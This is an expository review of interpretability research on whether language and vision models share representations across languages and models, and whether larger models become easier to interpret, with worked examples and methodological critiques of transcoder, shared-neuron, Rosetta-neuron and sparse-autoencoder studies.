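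These correlations rest on few models. The six Pythia models had no MMLU scores, and the significance level reported for size matches a sample of 16 models. Among those 16, size and MMLU score correlate at about 0.56, calculated from the paper's model list, so their effects are hard to separate. The models are also not fully independent. Five are smaller Qwen2.5 models that share a training corpus with the reference model, and three are Ministral 3 models, which are cut-down versions of a larger Mistral model, retrained to imitate it.

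Comparing models of different sizes within one family would be a cleaner test. Hu and colleagues included six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for this purpose, but they report correlations pooled across families. Between families, a higher MMLU score can reflect more or better training text. Llama 2 13B, trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens, scores 54.8%, while Qwen2.5-3B, from a family with a corpus of 18 trillion tokens, scores 65.6% with less than a quarter of the parameters. The stronger link with ability could therefore largely reflect differences in training data, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

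## Shared representations across languages in one model

A sentence and its translation have nearly the same meaning but may have no words in common, so comparing how a model represents them is a direct test of abstraction. If a language model encodes "small", "petit" and "小" in the same way, the encoding must depend on the meaning rather than the spelling. Comparing languages within one model also allows a stricter test than comparing separate models. Separate models have no directions in common, so researchers can only compare how each one arranges its inputs. Within one model, they can check whether the same features respond in both languages and whether a probe fitted to one language works on the other.

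### "The opposite of small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because of superposition, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's neurons. It approximately reproduces their output using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers then traced which features led to each answer.

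The route was similar in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of this route, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and added synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. Replacing the smallness features with heat features produced the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the question, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. These tests show that the model uses the shared features, which overlap alone can't show. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as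 on an ordinary synonym prompt before the answer changed. The method also gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so this example may be unusually clear.

To find out how general the sharing was, they took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of versions and each layer, they calculated

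overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does.

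This comparison shows a large difference between two models on the same texts. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training data. Each model also needs its own transcoder. A transcoder that divides concepts finely might have separate features for "large" in English and French, while a coarser one might merge them, so part of the difference could come from the transcoders rather than the models.

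The overlap score also differs from the share of one version's features that appear in the other. If each version activates 100 features, a score of 0.2 means they share about 33, and a score of 0.4 means they share about 57, so doubling the score less than doubles the number of shared features.

The score also rises with the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, considered whether meaningless activations accumulate in longer texts or whether the model might represent a passage's meaning better as it processes more of it. They compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then only the last. Translated last sentences overlapped more than translated first sentences, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. Both results favour the second explanation, although they present them as preliminary.

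### Neurons that every language uses

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tested English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German, using 1,000 sentences in each. They counted a neuron, by which they mean one row or column of a weight matrix, as related to a language if deleting it noticeably changed the model's output for sentences in that language. Neurons related to all six languages are "shared", and a language's other related neurons are "exclusive". The main measure is

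shared-neuron ratio = number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language

Both groups of neurons were small, each very roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. The ratio rose from one generation of models to the next. Within sets of similarly sized models from the same family, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the ratio's correlation with multilingual test scores averaged 0.92. Some of these sets contain only three models, and three unrelated points would produce a correlation that high about one time in eight. The pattern was similar across families, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall trend.

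Chen and colleagues found that sharing increased across successive generations of models of the same size, so size can't explain the increase. The generations differ in the amount and mixture of their training text and in their training methods, any of which could be responsible. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of size itself.

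The formula counts a neuron related to five of the six languages as "exclusive" to each of those five. If a new generation has learned much better Swahili, neurons already related to the other five languages may become related to Swahili too and move into the shared group. The ratio would then rise even if the model handled the other five languages exactly as before.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each kind of neuron matters by deleting each group and recording the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, per deleted neuron. In older models the two kinds mattered about equally, but in recent ones such as Qwen2.5 the shared neurons often mattered several orders of magnitude more. Perplexity exaggerates such gaps because it is the exponential of the loss. If a model starts with a perplexity of 10, a rise of 1 in the loss adds about 17 to the perplexity, while a rise of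 10 adds about 220,000, roughly 13,000 times as much.

Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign of "abstract thought". But a neuron that the model needs for every sentence may do something much more basic than represent meaning, such as keep activations within a workable range, and deleting it would also harm the model's performance in every language.

In the study's comparison of model sizes, the importance of shared neurons was low in Llama 3.2 1B, medium in Llama 3.2 3B and high in Llama 3.1 8B. But Meta made the two smaller models by pruning the 8B model and training them partly on the outputs of larger models, so the three models differ in training as well as size.

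*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) proposes that models share representations across languages because they lack the capacity to store every concept separately for each language. If so, larger models should share less, and the paper cites an earlier observation by Dufter and Schütze that too many parameters may harm multilingual performance. In the paper's experiments, however, neurons for the same concept became more alike across languages during training in both the 560-million-parameter and the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM models. The larger model's capacity may still have been small relative to its training data, just as redundancy in image networks depended on size relative to the training set.

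### Grammar features and controlled mixtures

Shared features also exist for grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was mostly English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model. Like a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that are rarely active, but it reconstructs those same activations. They also fitted linear probes for properties such as gender, number and tense in each language, and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

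For the same property, these sets of 32 features overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages caused most of that drop, lowering accuracy to 64%.

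Overlap was similar in the two models, which suggests that a model doesn't need balanced training text to share grammar across languages. However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained the autoencoders mainly on English text, which could have made sharing look more common than it is, because an autoencoder tends not to learn features that are rarely active on its training text. They did check that the autoencoders reconstructed other languages well, so this bias is less likely to be large.

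The balance of languages is easier to study in models trained for the purpose. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90% down to an equal 20%. Their larger models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and their smaller ones have 4 layers and about 68 million. For each transcoder feature they calculated p, the share of its activity that occurs in each language, and then

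multilingual score = −Σ p log p / log 5

The score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language, 0.43 for one that responds equally to two, and 1 for one that responds equally to all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English, with a peak around layers 5 and 6. The representations in the middle layers therefore don't have to be based on English. English still had some influence, as the overlap between its features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as its share of the training text grew.

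The 4-layer models showed no such peak, with similar scores in all layers. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. But the small models were also trained on different text, a collection of simple children's stories translated into all five languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth or size.

Training on a second language can also change how a model represents the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on the same amount of English, with and without training on another language. Adding the other language shifted the representations of English concepts, and the direction of the shift depended on which language was added. The differences were larger for words in context than for the initial vectors that represent individual tokens.

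### A two-language tree

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the peak in the middle layers. They assume that sentences have a hidden hierarchy. Its upper levels, roughly the meaning, are the same in every language, while its lower levels, roughly the vocabulary and local word order, differ. They test this on artificial languages. Each sentence is generated from a tree in which every symbol expands into a fixed number of symbols below it, according to randomly chosen rules. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower rules and words.

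In a very small version, each sentence has four tokens, split into two halves. Under the shared upper rule, one half expresses a hidden symbol P and the other expresses Q, in either order. The lower rules are as follows.

| Hidden symbol | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| P | "ab" or "ba" | "cc" or "dd" |
| Q | "aa" or "bb" | "cd" or "dc" |

The sentences "abaa" and "ccdc" are translations of each other, because both express P and then Q. Suppose a model has read three tokens, "aba" in language A or "ccc" in language B, and must predict the fourth. The best possible method is belief propagation, which passes probabilities for the hidden symbols up the tree and then back down.

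| Step | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tokens | a, b, a | c, c, c |
| Go up from the first half | It is P | It is P |
| Go up from the third token | The second half is P or Q, 50% each | The second half is P or Q, 50% each |
| Apply the shared rule | The second half is Q | The second half is Q |
| Go down to the fourth token | It must be a | It must be d |

The calculation starts and ends differently in the two languages, but the beliefs in the middle are the same. If successive layers of a network carry out successive steps, its representations of translated sentences should be most alike in the middle layers. They should not be identical there, because the network must still retain whether the third token was "a" or "c" to finish the calculation.

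Doshi and colleagues trained transformers with 8 layers on languages with four levels of rules, for which belief propagation takes seven steps. They measured similarity using information imbalance. This takes each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language and finds how highly the translation of that neighbour ranks among the neighbours of the translated sentence:

information imbalance = (2/N²) × sum of the N ranks

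The result is close to 0 if the neighbours match and about 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated. It fell in the middle layers of the trained transformers, much as in a theoretical network built to perform the calculation exactly. OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, showed a similar curve on English and Polish. Languages that shared more levels of rules had more similar representations. Transformers with more layers than the calculation required spread the same curve over all their layers, which fits the earlier evidence that deeper language models spread similar work over more layers.

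Similarity doesn't always peak in the middle of the network, however. When the training text never mixed the two languages, similarity was greatest near the end. If every tree has the same shape, a network can calculate its prediction in one final layer instead of descending the tree step by step. When the researchers let the shape of the trees vary, as the structure of natural sentences does, the peak was again in the middle.

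The researchers also tested a prediction of the theory on ordinary language models. Because the residual stream carries earlier information forward, much of what a middle layer contains is old and specific to one language. Subtracting the part of each layer that a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should leave mainly new, more abstract information. In Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, this subtraction made representations of English more similar to those of Romanian and Polish across most layers. The result is stronger evidence for the theory than the shape of the curve, since many other accounts would also predict language-specific processing near the input and output.

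### Learning from the bottom of the tree upwards

A network learns the rules of these languages from the surface upwards. In the small example, it must learn that "ab" and "ba" are two forms of the same thing before it can detect that P and Q always occur together. A network that has learned only the lower rules still identifies the "ab" in "aba" as P, but it gives "a" and "b" equal chances of coming next. In the experiments, the error on new sentences fell in steps as the training set grew, and each plateau matched the error of a theoretical network that had learned the rules only up to a certain level.

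Similarity between languages should therefore appear only once a network has learned the first shared level, and grow as it learns the levels above. Transformers behaved this way as their training sets grew. Models trained on natural language seem to follow a similar order. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) found that features specific to English or Japanese formed before meaningful shared ones in a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

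The amount of text in each language also matters. When Doshi and colleagues reduced one artificial language's share of a fixed total, its representations became less similar to those of the other language. They compared this with earlier measurements of a multilingual model, in which languages with a larger presence online were more similar to English, but the effect there was weaker. Information imbalance fell roughly as the share to the power −0.5 in the artificial languages and as online presence to the power −0.2 in the natural ones. A fourfold increase in share would thus halve the imbalance, while a fourfold increase in online presence would reduce it by about a quarter.

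These experiments vary training exposure but not the number of parameters. A larger model might learn more levels from the same text, but Doshi and colleagues did not widen their transformers to test this.

### The same neighbours or the same directions

Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity from alignment. Two languages are similar if a sentence and its translation have corresponding neighbours, each within its own language. They are aligned if the model also encodes the shared information along the same directions. A probe fitted to one language then works on the other, which makes alignment a form of abstraction, with language as the context.

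A model's representations of two languages can be similar without being aligned. The crossed arrangement of photographed and sketched cats and dogs would be an example if the two formats were languages. The distance between cat and dog is the same in both formats, but a probe fitted to one does no better than chance at telling cats from dogs in the other.

Even models trained on entirely different languages can have similar representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that CKA between such models, trained separately, rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while it stayed near zero for mismatched sentences. Although the title uses the word "alignment", this is similarity in Doshi and colleagues' sense, because separate models have no common directions to align.

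Training on text that never mixes two languages does little to make a model align them. In the small example, swapping P and Q leaves the shared rule unchanged, so text in language B alone is not enough to determine which of its pairs correspond to P in language A. A mixed sentence such as "abcd" is enough, because "cd" appears where "aa" or "bb" normally would and so must express Q.

To test this, Doshi and colleagues swapped each language-specific part of a sentence for its equivalent in the other language with probability ε, a controlled form of code-switching. They then fitted probes for the shared hidden symbols in one language and tested them on the other. With ε = 0, the representations became similar but never aligned, however much text the model was trained on. With some mixing, alignment appeared once the training set passed a threshold proportional to 1/ε. If a model needed 100,000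 sentences at a mixing rate of 10%, it would need about a million at 1%. Alignment depends on the number of mixed examples, so a larger training set can improve it even at a fixed mixing rate.

*Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on natural languages, using small 12-layer transformers trained on about 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. In one version of the text, a language model had translated some of the words in a third of the documents and about half of the sentences in another third. The researchers checked how often a sentence's nearest neighbour among 997 sentences in another language was its translation. Unlike a comparison of neighbours within each language, this test requires the two languages to occupy the same part of the space.

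Between English and Chinese, the success rate was 61.4% with mixed text and 5.5% without it. The gain persisted after later training on unmixed documents, and even words that had never appeared in a foreign sentence moved closer to their translations. Inserting random foreign words did not help, so the mixing has to be meaningful. But the better alignment did little for general performance. With the documents in the same order, the average score on a broad set of tests was 46.7 with mixed text and 46.4 without it.

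*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found a less consistent effect. Code-switched text improved translation retrieval between English and Dutch but worsened the already poor results between English and Chinese. Code-switching therefore doesn't reliably align distant languages, and the way researchers produce it may matter as much as the amount.

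Larger models seem to need less deliberate mixing of languages in their training data to develop shared representations. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. In all four models, the middle layers represented the two languages in a shared way to about the same extent. The translations may only have sped up sharing early in training and slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons.

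This contradicts the theory less directly than it might seem. One of their main measures is unaffected by any linear transformation between the two languages' representations, so it detects similarity but not alignment. They also found that the representations of a sentence and its translation point in closer directions than those of random pairs, but the same was true in an untrained model, perhaps because the two languages share names and other tokens.

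Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence against a strict version of the theory in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English paired with French, German or Spanish, and removed every document they identified as bilingual, about 2% of the text. The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Performance fell by only about 10% on questions about a passage in another language, and by at most 4% on tests of understanding and reasoning. Restoring the translated documents raised the translation score to 20.2, while restoring the code-switched ones raised it only to 12.4.

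The models could therefore connect languages even when trained on almost no mixed documents. One likely reason is that European languages share an alphabet, names, numbers and many related words, whereas the artificial languages have no tokens in common. Similarly, the small models that Rooryck and colleagues trained without mixed text failed to connect two languages mainly when their scripts differed. Another likely reason is that the filter looked for whole sentences in another language, so it would have missed many single foreign words.

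Training set size may explain some of the remaining difference. Two per cent of the 120 billion tokens in each of Shao and colleagues' original datasets is about 2.4 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 66 million words of mixed text in the other experiment. A large training set can therefore contain many links between languages even if they make up a small share of the text. If Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on more text than the smaller model, this could also help explain why its advantage was greatest between languages with different scripts.

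## Neurons that recur across models, and whether larger models are easier to interpret

If strong models come to represent inputs in similar ways, their representations might also become easier for people to understand. In the simplest case, each neuron would stand for one recognisable concept. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), reported a suggestion by Olah, a researcher known for visualising what image networks learn, that this kind of clarity falls, rises and falls again as models become stronger.

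Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret because a person can read their few numbers directly. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Still stronger models form crisp concepts that people recognise. Beyond about human-level performance, the concepts might stay crisp but become increasingly alien. The main evidence for this pattern was that Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. A stronger model isn't necessarily larger, since InceptionV1 has only about 7 million parameters and AlexNet has about 60 million.

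Olah later warned readers not to take the curve too seriously. In a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he wrote that he had made it for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition". In his informal examples, a model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. Large convolutional networks for digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier than the model with one hidden layer, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

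Olah also listed other possible reasons for the pattern. Networks that overfit their training data may be harder to interpret, and the harder ImageNet task may reduce overfitting. The more interpretable models may have less superposition. Overfitting may even cause superposition, because features that detect very specific cases are rare, and rare features are the easiest to store together. The pattern might also be specific to image models. He suspected a mixture of these causes, but thought superposition was the main one in language models.

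Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve applied to language, because one-layer transformers had turned out to be easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replied that current language models might not have reached the curve's rising part yet. This makes the curve hard to test, because without an independent measure of model strength, one can always attribute a fall in interpretability to the curve's first decline. A reader of the post suggested distinguishing the amount of a model's ability that people can explain from the share, since the amount could grow while the share shrinks.

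In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan questioned the image evidence. He argued that classifiers may appear to use nearly human concepts, but researchers can't be confident of this without knowing how the networks construct those concepts. Even simple concepts may be hard to extract, just as neuroscientists can't read a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain.

### Asking people what a unit responds to

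In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human participants to test how scale affects interpretability. The nine image models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They randomly sampled 84 units from each model, counting each convolutional channel as one unit.

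For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then decided which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Thirty people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were real photographs. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models did not have clearer units. Training on 400 million captioned images instead of about 1 million labelled ones did not help either, although that comparison also changed the training objective. Synthetic images designed to activate a unit strongly were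 less helpful than photographs.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When the researchers retested two models with slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. Participants had learned what activated a unit most but not how it behaved more generally.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this task. It repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. These show almost nothing about what the unit detects, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, probably by using the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the two choices.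 In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, which reverses the models' order. The correction doesn't show a large benefit of scale, but the original task could have missed a benefit of several points.

The study's range of sizes was also narrow, with the largest model only 13 times the size of the smallest. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with an automated score that correlates well with human results. According to the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they applied the score to every unit of 835 vision models. The models' average scores all fell in an intermediate range, with larger differences only among the best and worst models.

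However, the average might hardly change if a minority of units became much easier to interpret as models grew while the others became harder to interpret.

### Storing more features than neurons

One reason to expect clearer neurons in larger models is that they have more room, so they may need less superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, explain superposition with two features stored in one neuron. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the neuron's activation is

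h = f₁ − f₂

The next layer can recover the first feature as max(h, 0) and the second as max(−h, 0). This works if at most one is present. If both are present, they cancel, and the next layer wrongly treats both as absent.

Suppose two features share a neuron, and each is independently present in 5% of inputs. Both are present in only 0.25% of inputs, so the shared neuron rarely causes an error. A neuron devoted to the first feature would miss the second in 5% of inputs. The rarer the features, the more a network gains when they share a neuron.

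The example also shows that a feature can be present even when a linear probe scores poorly on it. The best linear readout of h explains only half the variance in each feature, however rare the features are, while the nonlinear readout above explains about 95% of it when features occur at a rate of 5%.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. For example, two neurons could carry f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Both respond to both features, but the network has stored only two features in two dimensions, and a rotation separates them perfectly.

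More neurons don't necessarily reduce superposition, because a larger network may also learn more features. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

### Matching neurons in language and vision models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that respond alike in independently trained models. They call these Rosetta neurons, after an earlier paper on vision models. They examined only neurons in the feed-forward parts of transformers, in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion.

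To compare two language models, the researchers gave both the same 10 million tokens of varied text. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and kept a pair only if each neuron correlated most strongly with the other. For vision, they used 50,000 generated images to match models that generate images with models that recognise them.

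The number of matched neurons R grew with the average number of neurons N in the two models as

R = c·N^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. At α = 0.6, doubling the neurons multiplies the matched count by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and cuts the matched share of all neurons by about a quarter. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. At the same exponent, the matched count would grow about 10-fold over that range, while the matched share would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

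The exponent is smaller when model size is measured in parameters, because parameter count grows faster than the number of neurons. The 50-fold increase in neurons comes with roughly 300 times as many parameters, so the exponent for parameters is very roughly 0.4. Ten times as many parameters would then give about 2.6 times as many matched neurons.

The fits are very close, with R² around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, too few to rule out other smooth curves. Some vision curves also switch from one family of image generators to another as size increases, so size is not the only thing that changes.

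Larger models offer more candidates for matching, which alone might have produced the growth. To test this, Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also shuffled one trained model's activations, so that each neuron kept its usual range of activity but its activations no longer corresponded to the same text or image as the other model's. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no consistent trend. The growth therefore depends on what the networks have learned and on their responses to the same inputs.

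Even with these controls, some matches may be weak, because the rule sets no minimum correlation. Two neurons with only weakly related activations can form a pair if neither has a better partner. A looser rule, which counted two neurons as a pair if each was among the other's several best matches, produced more pairs but similar exponents.

DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, was an exception. Its matched count did not rise steadily with size, although the count for its predecessor, DINOv2, did. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is a change in training that encourages some of DINOv3's internal representations to keep statistics from earlier in training. If so, the law depends on the training method as well as on size.

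### How features might compete for neurons

Dravid and colleagues attribute the slow growth to many features sharing a limited number of neurons. In their model, a network always has more features than neurons. The r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), where β is greater than 1, so importance falls quickly with rank.

Each feature has an isolation score, sᵣ. To calculate it, take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, and divide the variance that comes from the feature by the variance that comes from everything else. A score of 0 means the feature has no neuron in which it stands out, and a high score means it has a neuron almost to itself. The network chooses the scores to maximise

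Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The limit grows with N because each neuron adds a fixed amount of room. The logarithm means that making a confused signal somewhat clearer helps more than making a clear signal clearer still.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. The value of a little extra is r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ), and setting this equal for all such features gives

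sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and 0 for the rest

For large networks, r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The table shows the scores for β = 2 when r₀ doubles from 10 to 20, which takes roughly four times as many neurons.

| Feature rank | Isolation in the smaller network | Isolation in the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

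Suppose a feature needs a score of at least 3 for its neuron to be matched with one in another model. The smaller network has 5 such features and the larger one has 10, so the count doubles while the number of neurons quadruples. The already matched features also become cleaner. Features that share neurons haphazardly seldom produce matches, because two networks are unlikely to mix them in the same way.

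The general exponent is 1/β, so an observed exponent of 0.6 would require β to be about 1.7. Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately in the trained models, so their theory explains why growth might be slow but does not predict how slow it would be. In simulations, they recovered the exponents that the theory predicts, but they had given the simulated networks the theory's isolation scores. The simulations therefore test whether the matching method can find isolated features, not whether real networks allocate their neurons as the theory describes.

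### Clearer matched neurons among confused ones

The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as models grow, while the other neurons remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues tested this in language models by comparing each neuron's output with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. They measured how strongly the neuron favoured a small set of tokens using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Average kurtosis rose with model size among matched neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero among the others.

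For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As the vision models grew, GPT-5.4 classified a rising share of matched neurons as monosemantic, and a falling share of unmatched ones. As a check, they asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like the easy version of the 2023 task, this method is limited by its focus on images that activate a neuron strongly.

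Selection could explain part of the rise, because matched neurons are a smaller share of a larger model and may be more strictly selected. If ten neurons have selectivity scores from 1 to 10, matching only the top one instead of the top two raises the matched average from 9.5 to 10, although no neuron has changed. But it also raises the average of the unmatched neurons from 4.5 to 5, because the second-best neuron joins them. In the vision models, the unmatched neurons became less monosemantic, which selection alone doesn't explain.

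This split could also explain how some neurons become clearer with scale while the averages in the 2023 study stay flat. Suppose that as models grow, the matched share of neurons falls from 20% to 10%, and the share of matched neurons that are clear rises from 60% to 80%. If the clear share of unmatched neurons falls from 30% to 28%, the overall average falls from 36% to about 33%. A larger model can therefore have clearer matched neurons, and more of them in total, even though a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to be clear.

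In the larger Pythia models, code and mathematics also made up a greater share of the texts that most strongly activated the matched neurons, and general prose and conversation made up a smaller share. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons did not show this shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of data for the same number of tokens, so the shift can't come from seeing more code. This comparison isolates model size better than most in this field, although width and depth still vary together.

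A matched neuron can be specific enough to pick out a single programming language. Dravid and colleagues used one neuron in Pythia-6.9B to select JavaScript from functions written in six languages. They measured the result with F1, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions found. The neuron scored 0.98, compared with 0.06 for random selection and 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript. Training GPT-2 on the selected code worked almost as well as training it on all the correctly labelled JavaScript. The researchers had chosen this neuron because it responded strongly to JavaScript in other text, so it isn't typical of matched neurons.

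### What one-to-one matching can miss

Larger models may have as much in common as smaller ones, even though a smaller share of their neurons match. Suppose one network gives each of two features, f₁ and f₂, its own neuron, while another represents them with one neuron for f₁ + f₂ and one for f₁ − f₂. If the features are independent and equally variable, no neuron in one network has a correlation above about 0.71 with any neuron in the other. Yet the two networks contain identical information, and a measure that ignores rotation, such as CKA, would give them a perfect score.

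The matched share could also fall because near-copies of neurons accumulate within a network, without any increase in superposition. If a wide network has ten near-copies of a neuron and another network has one, the method can keep only one pair, even though all eleven neurons respond to the same feature. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that the matched neurons are only part of what models share, because attention heads, circuits and groups of neurons can also perform the same computation in different models.

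Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how finely one divides concepts. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if the concepts are species.

### Features that divide as researchers extract more

Sparse autoencoders, which Brinkmann and colleagues used to find shared grammar features, avoid the dependence on single neurons by looking for directions in a model's activations. They convert an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Each entry in the list, called a latent, has its own direction, and the rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of these directions multiplied by the latents' values. In a common version, training minimises

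‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activity, so that each input uses few latents. If a model stores rare features in superposition, each latent might recover one of them. The researcher chooses both λ and the number of latents.

Increasing the number of latents can reveal new features, but it can also split existing ones into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation marks can divide into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The same paper cites a finding that when researchers doubled the number of latents, only about a third of those in the larger autoencoder represented new concepts. The others represented concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but were active less often.

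Splitting can make a model look less abstract than it is. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a model may use a general concept of punctuation even when a large autoencoder has no latent for it.

In a related problem called absorption, a general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), one latent responds to female names and another to "Lily". Training may push the general latent to respond to every female name except "Lily". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others".

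This happens because of the penalty on activity. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for female names and one for this particular name. Two separate latents would each have a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along the sum would rebuild the vector just as well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower training loss by leaving the general latent off, even though the model's representation of "Lily" includes the general direction.

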